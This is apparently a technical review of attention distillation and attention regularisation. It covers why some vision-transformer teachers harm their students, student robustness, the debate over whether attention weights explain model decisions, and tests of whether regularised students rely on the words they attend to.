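Some widely used vision transformers are bad teachers of attention. In a May 2026 preprint, later revised, Qin and colleagues tested 20 pre-trained teachers from 11 families using Li and colleagues' two procedures, attention copying and attention distillation. They trained each student, a standard vision transformer the same size as its teacher, from random parameters on ImageNet for 20 epochs, with three random seeds. They compared it with the same student trained for 20 epochs without a teacher.

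Seven families improved the student and four made it worse. The harmful families were DINOv2, which learns from images without labels; a version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image; CLIP, which learns to match images with captions; and BEiTv2, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images. For the teachers of the size called "small", the changes in accuracy were (in percentage points, from 63.1 per cent without a teacher):

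| Teacher | Attention copying | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | +12.2 | +12.4 |
| iBOT | +11.9 | +12.1 |
| DINO | +11.1 | +12.0 |
| MoCo v3 | +4.8 | +7.5 |
| DINOv2 with registers | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| DINOv2 | −3.2 | −1.5 |

The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.2 points, so chance doesn't explain the split. The largest loss, 5.1 points, came from copying the larger DINOv2 model with registers.

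Only six of the 20 teachers harmed the student, and these failures are not all independent, because four of the six teachers were versions of DINOv2. The other two were a CLIP model and a BEiTv2 model, so only DINOv2 provides evidence that a family fails at every size.

Qin and colleagues extended distillation to 100 epochs for two good and two harmful teachers, but the students of the harmful teachers still lagged. The same difference between good and harmful teachers appeared on three sets of plant and animal photographs. On the 2017 set, the student scored 26.6 per cent without a teacher, 44.7 with DeiT and 24.4 with DINOv2.

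The harmful teachers are not poor models in general. Qin and colleagues also initialised parts of a student with a teacher's weights and then trained the whole student. DINOv2's feed-forward weights raised accuracy from 65.3 to 69.2 per cent, while its attention weights lowered it to 63.7. Using both raised it to 71.0. CLIP's attention weights lowered accuracy by 0.9 points when used alone, but raised it by 5.4 points when added to the feed-forward weights. The same attention weights can help or harm a student, depending on the rest of the network.

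Copying the teacher's values as well as its attention would fix the student in the "not good" example, but with DINOv2, a student that took only the teacher's value vectors lost about 16 points with copying and 8 with distillation. Taking only the queries or only the keys also did more harm than taking the attention maps. With DeiT, all of these variants helped.

### Adding the teacher's missing parts

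The four harmful families have components that the standard student lacks. DINOv2 uses LayerScale, which multiplies each entry of a block's output by a learned factor. CLIP normalises its vectors an extra time before the first layer. BEiTv2 uses LayerScale and adds a relative position bias to each attention score. This bias is a learned number that depends on the relative position of the two image patches.

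Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the student without their trained values, so the student had to learn those values from scratch. All four families then helped. With the small DINOv2 teacher, the change went from −3.2 to +13.7 points for copying and from −1.5 to +10.2 points for distillation.

These gains are measured against a student that has the extra components but no teacher. That student reached 60.1 per cent, below the standard student's 63.1, so the components alone did not raise accuracy. Measured against the standard student, the gains are about 10.7 and 7.2 points, still a complete reversal.

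BEiTv2 needed both of its components:

| BEiTv2 student | Attention copying | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −4.5 | −1.7 |
| With LayerScale | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| With relative position bias | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| With both | +17.9 | +10.2 |

A researcher who adds one missing component and sees little change can't conclude that the architecture is irrelevant.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the choice of loss explained the results. They replaced cross-entropy with squared error, absolute error and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and varied the weight of each. With every loss, a larger weight increased both the benefit to students of good teachers and the harm to students of harmful ones.

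Nor did the failures follow from how the teachers had learned. For each suspected cause, Qin and colleagues found a counterexample:

- DINOv2 learns by matching its own predictions for different views of an image, but so does DINO, which helps.
- CLIP learns from images and captions, but so does SigLIP2, which helps.
- BEiTv2 learns to fill in hidden parts of images, but so do MAE and iBOT, which both help.
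- DINOv2 learned from a specially assembled collection of about 142 million images, but SAM also learned from a collection of its own, and it helps.
- DINOv2 puts a lot of attention on a few uninformative tokens, but so does DeiT, which helps.
- Qin and colleagues had to adapt DINOv2 to a different patch size, but CLIP needed no such change and still fails.

The first five counterexamples show that a teacher can have the suspect property and still help, so none of those properties is enough to cause failure by itself. The last shows only that a teacher can fail without a change of patch size. Several causes could also act together. The direct test would be to train two teachers that differ only in the suspect component and compare their students. Qin and colleagues propose this experiment but leave it for future work.

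How good the teacher's attention looks, or how well it scores on localisation, doesn't predict how well the student does either. Qin and colleagues drew boxes around the regions that each teacher's CLS token attended to, and measured how often the boxes matched the objects in 2,000 images. In the last layer, DINO scored 79.9 per cent, DINOv2 69.8, CLIP 68.9 and DeiT 51.6. DeiT's attention had the lowest score but was among the most useful to students.

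If the student's design can't change, matching the teacher's internal vectors may be safer than matching its attention. With the larger DINOv2 teacher, matching vectors raised a standard student's accuracy by 1.7 points, while attention distillation lowered it by 2.3. Once the student had LayerScale, attention distillation raised accuracy more, by 9.5 points compared with 5.1 for matching vectors. But Tian, Xu and Li (2026) found in *Distillation Dynamics* that matching internal vectors in the later layers of a larger vision transformer can also harm a smaller one, because the teacher spreads information over more dimensions than the student has.

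### Why the missing parts matter

Qin and colleagues attribute the failures to the student's inability to match the teacher's attention. They measured the divergence between the two in each layer after distillation. A standard student matched the teacher almost perfectly in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three. A student with the teacher's components stayed close to the teacher in every layer.

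If this were the whole explanation, leaving out the last three layers should remove the harm. Qin and colleagues tried this with DINOv2, along with two other changes to the standard student:

| Change to the procedure | Attention copying | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| First nine layers only | −3.7 | −3.2 |
| Teacher's ninth-layer map in the last three layers | +0.8 | −5.4 |
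| Ten times the penalty on the last three layers | not applicable | −8.6 |
| LayerScale added to the student | +13.7 | +10.2 |

A standard student can closely match the teacher's attention in the first nine layers, but a student that learned only those layers' attention did worse than one that learned all twelve. The poor match in the last layers therefore looks more like a symptom of the problem than its cause.

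Attention copying seems to be even stronger evidence against the explanation. In the original procedure, the student receives the teacher's finished attention maps, so it necessarily matches them. Yet copying from the harmful teachers did more damage than distillation.

However, Qin and colleagues describe copying in two ways. In one place, the student takes over the teacher's attention weight matrices and keeps them frozen. In another, it uses the teacher's attention maps. These procedures differ because the frozen matrices produce different maps when applied to the student's own vectors. The BEiTv2 results fit the first description better. Adding a relative position bias changed the copying result considerably, but this bias acts on attention scores, so it should make no difference to a student that receives finished maps. The copying students may therefore never have had the teacher's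 attention, and their failure is weaker evidence than it first appears.

LayerScale raises another difficulty. If a block ends by multiplying a vector *h* by a matrix *W*, and γ is the list of LayerScale factors, then:

$$\gamma\odot(Wh)=\big(\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big)h$$

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and diag(γ) is the matrix with the factors on its diagonal. The right-hand side is an ordinary block with a different matrix, so a standard student can compute anything that a student with LayerScale can, including DINOv2's attention. LayerScale changes how the student trains, because it alters the size of each block's output at the start and the size of its gradients.

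The training settings are therefore another plausible cause. Qin and colleagues used the same settings for all 20 teachers. They took most of them from Li and colleagues, who had chosen them for teachers that worked. Qin and colleagues argue that changing the learning rate would also change the result without a teacher. That is true, but they could tune the learning rate separately for both students and compare the best results. Until someone does this, it remains possible that a standard student can learn from DINOv2 with different settings.

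The repair is well supported, though the reason for it is unsettled. It comes from a form of attention transfer that constrains every head in every layer, so a BERT student penalised only on its last layer's CLS attention is probably less likely to fail this way.

### A close match with less robustness

A student can also match the teacher's attention closely and do well on ordinary test images, but handle unusual ones less well. Ponnock studied this in a single-author preprint from August 2026, using one teacher and three random seeds. Teacher and student were both small vision transformers of the same design, so missing components could not have caused the result. The teacher had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

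Ponnock compared distilled students with fine-tuned ones, which started from the teacher's weights. On images held out from training, the KL divergence between the distilled students' attention and the teacher's averaged 0.017 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). For the fine-tuned students, it was 1.65 nats, about 97 times as large. The divergence was at or below 0.042 nats in every layer of every distilled student.

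Ponnock measured robustness as a student's accuracy on unusual images divided by its accuracy on ordinary images of the same categories. A student that correctly classifies 80 per cent of ordinary images and 40 per cent of unusual ones scores 0.5. The unusual images came from four test sets: photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, artistic renderings, sketches, and a newly collected version of the ordinary test set.

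Training stopped when accuracy had not risen by at least 0.1 points for 25 epochs. Ponnock then repeated the distillation runs without this rule, for the full 300 epochs. The gap in the table is the fine-tuned student's robustness minus the distilled student's:

| Seed | Early stop (epochs) | Accuracy at early stop (per cent) | Accuracy after full schedule | Gap at early stop | Gap after full schedule |
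|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 145 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Second | 220 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Third | 290 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

The fine-tuned students were 89.0 to 89.3 per cent accurate. At the early stop, the first distilled student had nearly the same attention as the teacher but still had a lot to learn. It was less accurate than even the students trained from scratch, which reached about 85 per cent in 290 to 300 epochs.

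After the full schedule, the gap for two of the three seeds was below 0.01, the threshold Ponnock had set in advance, so most of the original gap came from stopping too soon. The stopping rule worked badly because accuracy kept rising slowly, by amounts smaller than the measurement noise of about 0.44 points, and a run could therefore appear to have levelled off at almost any time.

The attention hardly changed during the extra training. In the first seed, a measure of how similarly different patches attend had settled by epoch 24, while robustness kept improving until about epoch 294. The student's gains after the early stop probably came from changes in what information it takes from each position and how it processes that information.

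The gap does not close on every kind of image. On the hard photographs, the fine-tuned students consistently stayed ahead by 0.025 to 0.038, a difference obscured by the average over four test sets. On artificially corrupted images, such as ones with added noise, the fully trained distilled students scored 0.707 to 0.712, compared with 0.755 for a fine-tuned student and 0.722 for one trained from scratch. Ponnock tested only one fine-tuned student and one trained from scratch on these images, but the gap is about as large as the early-stopping gaps.

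The gap at the early stop also depends on how robustness is defined. Many researchers instead ask whether a model does better on unusual images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. When Ponnock recalculated the results this way, the distilled student was more robust than the fine-tuned one in two of the three seeds. The comparison after the full schedule is more reliable because the students' ordinary accuracies are similar by then.

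### Changing the attention deliberately

Ponnock also tested whether the structure of the attention affects robustness, by adding a penalty that discourages different patches from attending to the same places. Ponnock measured this overlap, called redundancy, by comparing each patch's attention with the average for its head. Redundancy was 0.468 in the distilled students and 0.513 in the fine-tuned ones. The strongest of four penalties lowered it to 0.444, a drop about half the size of the difference between the two groups.

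The penalties had no detectable effect on robustness. When Ponnock compared students of equal accuracy, the average changes in robustness for the four penalties, from weakest to strongest, were −0.003, +0.008, +0.002 and 0.000. With only three seeds, the 95 per cent intervals extended at least 0.026 to either side, so the penalties could still have an effect as large as some of the early-stopping gaps.

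The penalty also changed attention very little by another measure. Even with the strongest penalty, the students' attention was 0.0135 nats from the teacher's, at least as close as without the penalty. The test changed one summary of the attention maps but barely changed the maps themselves, so it would probably have shown little effect even if attention mattered a great deal. It also moved redundancy away from the fine-tuned students' level, and moving it toward that level could still have an effect.

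Ponnock concludes that the missing robustness is consistent with a deficit in the student's features, the information it computes at each position. This seems reasonable, mainly because robustness improved while attention stayed the same. But Ponnock did not measure the features directly, and the penalty experiment adds little support.

### Finding out what went wrong

When attention regularisation doesn't improve a student, these results suggest checking four things, starting with the cheapest:

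1. **The divergence in each layer.** Measure it on inputs held out from training, separately for every layer and head that the penalty covers. If it is high everywhere, the penalty may be too weak or the program may be comparing the wrong positions. If it is high only in the last layers, the architecture is the first suspect. A low divergence rules out a failed copy, but not an incompatible student.
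2. **The architecture.** When the teacher is a network, list the components that it has and the student lacks, such as scaling factors, extra normalisation and position biases. Add all of them together, with untrained values, and compare the new student with an identical one that trains without the penalty.
3. **The weight of the penalty.** Try several values, including zero. If accuracy falls steadily as the weight rises, the target is harming this student, and a stronger penalty won't help. The right range has to be found for each student, since Balachandran and Prashant showed that one coefficient can act with very different strength on a residual network and on MobileNetV2.
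4. **The length of training.** Run the students with and without the penalty to the end of their schedules, and keep intermediate copies so that they can be compared at equal accuracy. This comes last because it costs the most and didn't rescue the standard students of DINOv2, even after 100 epochs.

A student that passes all four checks may simply have a poor target, because the teacher's attention needn't show what its decision depended on.

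## Whether the teacher's attention shows why it decided

A target built from the teacher's attention reflects the teacher's reasons only if the teacher's decision depended on the positions with high attention weights. Someone who only wants a better student, or a ranking of attribution methods by how well students learn from them, doesn't need to assume this, but anyone who claims to have passed on the teacher's reasons has to defend the assumption.

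Researchers have argued about the assumption since 2019, when three papers tested it, mostly on text classifiers with a recurrent encoder such as a BiLSTM. An attention layer combined the encoder's vectors, and the classifier received only the weighted sum. This setup favours attention as an explanation, because everything the classifier used passed through the attention layer. In BERT, each layer adds its attention output to the vector it received, so the CLS vector enters the last layer already containing information from the eleven earlier layers, and the last layer's attention weights don't show where that information came from.

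### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They scored each word by the size of its gradient, with the attention weights held fixed, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They then compared both rankings with the attention weights using Kendall's τ. The ranges cover the two classes in each dataset:

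| Texts | Gradient, BiLSTM | Deletion, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Agreement was much higher with the averaging encoder, which processes each word separately. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the BiLSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer.

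Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the many unimportant words in a text add noise to τ. But the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was higher by 0.2 or more on average. They don't treat either gradients or deletion as the ground truth about a model.

The result may not carry over to BERT. Pruthi and colleagues found that their teacher's attention shared 22 per cent of its top tokens with the other six methods on average, and that those six shared 20 per cent with one another. This low agreement counts against all the methods about equally.

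### Different attention, same answer

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly, keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and the median change in that probability was 0.006. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For this review, the search found weights concentrated on "was", and the output was again 0.01. Many texts in their datasets had alternative weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. The main exception was the diabetes patients' records, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the output.

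Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these alternative weights are weaker evidence than they seem. The search picks weights for each text separately and ignores the parameters that normally compute them, so there may be no model that would produce them all. The search also has a lot of freedom, because an IMDb review in this dataset has 179 tokens on average and the search can adjust the weight on each one to reproduce a single number.

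Different attention weights can produce the same output. If three words have values of −2, −1 and 1, the original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give −1.1, and so do alternative weights of 0.7, 0 and 0.3. The alternative gives the second word no weight, but that word still contributed −0.3 under the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can be one explanation of a decision without being the only one.

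Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. They first checked whether a model needs its learned attention at all by fixing all the weights to be equal. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, and it hardly changed on two sets of news texts. If equal weights work just as well, shuffling the learned ones can't reveal much. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds. On diabetes records without the diagnosis, attention varied so much between seeds that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.

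Finally, they trained whole models to imitate a base model's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each text, the loss was:

$$L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a_a\,\|\,a_b)$$

Here *ŷ* and *a* are the predictions and attention weights of the new model (subscript *a*) and the base model (subscript *b*). TVD is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no prediction is the difference between the two probabilities. This is attention regularisation with the sign reversed, so it rewards the new model for moving its attention away from the base model's.

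One IMDb model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained reached a divergence of 0.615 from the base model's attention, with an F1 of 0.905 and predictions that differed by 0.022 on average. A single consistent model can therefore attend to very different positions from the base model and give nearly the same answers. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, but point out that predictions changed more, for the same change in attention, than in the text-by-text search. With λ at zero, the new model's attention diverged from the base model's by only 0.043, so attention doesn't normally diverge as far as 0.615 unless the model is trained to make it do so.

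The adversarial and base models are different models and may reach the same answers in different ways, so the adversarial model doesn't show that the base model's attention misrepresents how it decides. That conclusion would require the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, under which models with the same predictions must share a reasoning process. The experiment does show that a model's attention can't be inferred from its answers. More generally, researchers can train models whose attention omits inputs they still use.

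### Removing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the narrower claim that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran the classifier. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes per task.

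Removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item. When the random item mattered more, the two usually had similar weights. The weights were therefore informative about which items affected the output. But in models that attended over sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, although most texts had only a handful of sentences.

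The top sentence may still have mattered. If three sentences in a review complain about the service, the decision may depend on all three and yet stay the same when any one is removed. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed. They ordered the items by attention weight, by the gradient with respect to that weight, or by the product of the two. With a good ranking, the decision should change after few removals.

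In every model with an encoder, texts in which the gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered texts in which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the product of gradient and attention often worked slightly better than ordering by gradient alone. In models that attended over words, the decision often stayed the same until most of the words had been removed, even though a few words had received nearly all the attention.

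The encoder again made a large difference. When it could mix only neighbouring words, decisions changed after far fewer removals. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results with the averaging encoder. Both papers are good evidence against presenting the few words a recurrent model attends to most as its reasons, but neither supports the claim that attention is meaningless.

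### Large weights on small vectors

An attention weight is only one of the two factors that determine what a position contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position *i* as:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

Here α*ᵢⱼ* is the attention weight, and *f*(*x*ⱼ) is the value vector at position *j* multiplied by the matrix that follows attention. They measure a position's contribution by the length of α*ᵢⱼf*(*x*ⱼ). A position with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. One with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, more than three times as much despite its lower weight.

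In BERT, the differences are usually smaller. Across 992 Wikipedia passages, the vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22 per cent around their average. For most tokens, length was almost unrelated to attention weight (a rank correlation of −0.06), so ignoring length would mainly add noise to a training target.

In BERT, rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of frequent words by giving them shorter vectors, and a target made from attention weights alone would systematically give words like "the" too much importance.

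A researcher could instead build the target from the lengths of the weighted vectors. This would account for the vectors' size but not their direction. A long vector contributes nothing to the decision if its direction has no effect on the classifier's output, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT before any fine-tuning for classification, so their results don't show how well these lengths would identify the words that determine how a film review is classified.

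### Positions that contain other words

By the last layer of a transformer, the vector at "film" may hold more information about "boring" than about "film". Suppose that in the second layer of a two-layer model, CLS gives 0.8 of its attention to "film" and 0.2 to "boring". In the first layer, "film" gave 0.7 of its attention to "boring" and 0.3 to itself, and "boring" attended only to itself. Traced back to the original words, CLS's attention is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76 on "boring" and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 on "film". Highlighting the word with the largest last-layer weight would therefore wrongly pick "film" over "boring".

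Abnar and Zuidema developed ways of tracing attention back through all the layers. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that the traced scores agree better than raw attention does with importance measured by gradients or by deletion. However, tracing still treats a position's attention weight as its contribution and leaves out the feed-forward blocks.

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, found that more mixing before the attention layer also made attention less plausible, meaning that it agreed less well with human highlights. They studied recurrent models because preliminary tests suggested they were unlikely to find a single layer or head with plausible attention in BERT-like models. This result is about plausibility, but the same mixing also makes it hard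 to say which words the attention refers to.

### Tokens that collect attention without content

Some tokens receive a lot of attention but contribute very little. In BERT, the main example is SEP, a separator token that marks the end of a text. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to SEP as a way of doing nothing when the text contains nothing relevant to that head. The head must still put its attention somewhere, because softmax makes the weights sum to 1 even when no word is relevant.

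Kobayashi and colleagues found support for this idea. SEP received large attention weights but had small vectors, and the more attention it received, the smaller its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). The pattern was weaker for CLS (−0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25).

In left-to-right language models, the first token often plays this role, and researchers call it an attention sink. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports an example from a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Tokens 100 positions back appeared to receive 3.7 times as much attention as tokens five positions back, because the sampling had made the 100-token distance coincide with the start of the text. The paper excludes that distance from its analysis of how attention declines with distance.

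A researcher who keeps the top 10 per cent of tokens by attention could therefore select mostly separators and full stops. Removing them and rescaling the rest is sensible, but a tiny remainder can become the whole target, as it can when Arib and colleagues delete the attention on the hidden solution. The student would then learn a strong preference from a head that was probably doing nothing.

### Attention in current language models

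Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested whether attention in an open model can explain the answers of a closed one. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how the balance between "yes" and "no" shifted. For the five open models whose internals they could read, they also measured how much attention each sentence received.

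The open models attended to much the same sentences. One model's average attention accounted for a median of 90 per cent of the variation in another's. But it accounted for only 0.5 per cent, and at best 4.2 per cent, of the variation in how another open model's answer shifted when a sentence was missing. By contrast, the shifts in one open model's answer accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in another's shifts.

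These figures compare one model's attention with another's behaviour, whereas attention regularisation assumes that a teacher's attention explains its own decisions. This mismatch probably matters little here because the models' attention is so similar. For a pair of models with these median values, the second model's own attention could account for at most about 14 per cent of the variation in its shifts.

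A more serious problem is that the comparison uses signed shifts. Chlenski and colleagues count a shift towards "yes" as positive and a shift towards "no" as negative, but attention is never negative. Suppose two sentences receive 0.8 and 0.2 of the attention in each of two prompts, and deleting each one separately shifts the answer by 4 and 1 in the first prompt and by −4 and −1 in the second. Attention then correlates perfectly with the sizes of the shifts but has zero correlation with the signed shifts. Comparing attention with absolute sizes would be fairer, and attention might do considerably better.

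The study shows more clearly that the phrase "the model's attention" is ambiguous. Average attention and attention traced through the layers were almost unrelated, with one accounting for at most 5.4 per cent of the variation in the other. Two researchers could therefore extract quite different targets from the same teacher and both truthfully say they had used its attention.

Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of small language models, which raised the attention these tokens received from nearby positions by 16 to 24 per cent. Prediction didn't improve. The change had no effect in GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model, may have harmed a larger one, and had mixed effects in OPT. Replacing prepositions with line breaks hurt OPT more than replacing other words did at 76 per cent of the distances tested. Dangal and Shakya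 conclude that such tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive.

Their intervention raised the average attention weight in the smaller Llama model from 0.0112 to 0.0139, a small change in absolute terms. They also checked the increase only at short distances but looked for benefits at longer ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that attention makes no difference, though it does show that a token can be important even when attending to it more doesn't help.

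Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, still defend attention as an explanation and argue that the formal arguments against it are wrong. They isolate the part of an attention matrix that affects the output and report that this part is necessary and sufficient for predicting the model's answers on tasks that require context. Their defence covers a processed version of attention, so it gives little support to using raw weights as the student's target. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that neither side of the debate has definitive theoretical support and that both rely mainly on experiments.

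Many researchers now combine attention with other methods. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) builds it into established explanation methods, and describes earlier work that multiplies attention weights by their gradients, similar to the product that did well for Serrano and Smith. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, and checks it by removing the highest-weighted sentences to see whether the prediction changes.

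### Whether good teaching is evidence of faithfulness

Attention taught BERT students better than any other source that Pruthi and colleagues tried, and it is tempting to conclude that it must have captured the teacher's reasons. An experiment by Wiegreffe and Pinter shows why this doesn't follow. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and used another model's attention weights to combine the results. Its F1 scores were:

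| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention captures a meaningful kind of importance. That seems right, but it is a word's importance to the task rather than to the BiLSTM's decision, since the simple network had no information about how the BiLSTM used its weights. The simple network also received those weights at test time, so some of the gain could come from weights that revealed the BiLSTM's answer.

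On IMDb, the adversarial model scored 0.905, but its attention weights did worse than equal weights when used in the simple network. The adversarial model did compute its answers with those weights, and they worked because its encoder had moved the relevant information to the positions it attended to. The simple network received only uninformative words at those positions. Attention can therefore help determine one model's decisions and still be useless for teaching another.

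Conversely, highlights can teach a student well without showing how the teacher decided. Human highlights do this, and the attention that Fernandes and colleagues optimised for teaching may too.

Gains in reproducing the teacher's mistakes are better evidence, because knowledge of the task alone wouldn't produce them. But two models that start from the same pretrained weights may share errors for reasons unrelated to the highlights, so the rate at which the student repeats the teacher's mistakes has to be compared with the rate for a student trained without highlights.

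The most direct evidence comes from intervening on the teacher. Pruthi and colleagues did this when they measured a comprehensiveness score for attention, and the result suggests that at least some of the most-attended words mattered to their BERT teacher.

A stricter test would use a teacher whose reason for a decision is known. For example, a researcher could train the teacher on reviews in which every mention of "Friday" comes with a negative label, then confirm that adding the word to a glowing review changes the prediction to negative. If the teacher's attention is faithful, it should be focused on "Friday" in such reviews. If it were focused on "wonderful" and "moving" instead, students trained on it might still agree with the teacher on almost every ordinary review, but the researcher would know that they had not learned the teacher's reason from its attention.

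## Whether the student relies on what it attends to

Attention regularisation also assumes that changing where the student attends changes which parts of the input its decision depends on. If this is false, training on even a perfectly faithful target will change the student's attention but leave its decision dependent on the same parts of the input.

The assumption can fail because earlier layers mix information between words. If an earlier layer has copied information about "refund" into the vector at "boring", the student can attend to "boring", as its target requires, and still base its prediction on "refund".

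### How to test reliance

The most direct test is to compute the comprehensiveness score for the student instead of the teacher, by measuring how far the student's confidence falls when the highlighted words are deleted. Suppose deleting "dreadfully boring" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.70 in a student trained without a target. If the same deletion lowers it from 0.95 to 0.40 in the regularised student, the penalty has increased reliance on those words. If it lowers it only to 0.70, the penalty has changed the student's attention but not its reliance on those words.

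*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) describes a stricter version for models that answer questions about images. The model answers each question three times: with all the objects in the image, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. It passes if its answer stays the same with the relevant objects and changes with the irrelevant ones. The second condition detects guessing, because a model that calls every banana yellow would give the same answer whichever objects it received.

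Deleting words produces unnatural inputs, so researchers also replace them, for instance changing "dreadfully boring" to "utterly gripping" and checking that the student's answer flips. They can also score each word's effect on the answer with an attribution method that was not used in training. Or they can plant a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data, and train the student with an attention target that gives the shortcut no weight.

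Measuring accuracy on unfamiliar data is a weaker form of the shortcut test, because nobody knows exactly which shortcuts the student has learned or whether the new data would expose them. Most of the evidence from human highlights comes from this weaker test.

### Gains on unfamiliar texts

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained a BERT student on about 550,000 sentence pairs to decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had explained each label by highlighting words and writing a sentence. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the written explanation picks out "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". The penalty was the squared difference between the target attention and the CLS token's attention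 in the last layer, applied to the three heads that benefited most.

In this dataset, SNLI, the hypothesis alone often gives away the label. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a model gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis, and MNLI is a separate dataset for the same task. As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target among the words of each sentence. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaging MNLI's two test sets:

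| Test pairs | No target | Shuffled target | Real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 89.50 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 78.84 | 80.15 |
| MNLI | 72.40 | 71.37 | 73.28 |

The results with and without the real target are averages over 25 seeds. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common rules of thumb about syntax fail, the real target raised accuracy from 56.8 to 58.4 per cent. On ANLI, which people wrote to be difficult for models, it made no clear difference.

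The control shows that the choice of words matters, since the shuffled target did worse than no target. It also casts doubt on Stacey and colleagues' suggestion that the student may have done better on SNLI-hard because it attended more to the premise. The share of attention on the premise and the separator that follows it did rise from 23 to 51 per cent when all 12 heads had a penalty. But they shuffled the premise and the hypothesis separately, so the shuffled target put just as much attention on the premise as the original did.

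It is less clear that the student stopped relying on the hypothesis alone. If it had, it should have improved most where the hypothesis is misleading. The gain on SNLI-hard is about twice the gain on SNLI, but the student also makes twice as many errors there, so the real target removed about 4 per cent of the errors on both. It removed 3 to 4 per cent on MNLI and HANS. The student seems more likely to have improved slightly overall than to have stopped using a shortcut.

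Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, found much larger gains outside the training distribution. They trained students on SST, a set of short film reviews, and also tested them on other reviews. When they penalised the absolute difference between the last layer's attention and the highlights, accuracy went from 94.2 to 93.9 per cent on SST itself, from 89.8 to 96.2 on longer film reviews, and from 92.1 to 94.8 on restaurant reviews from Yelp.

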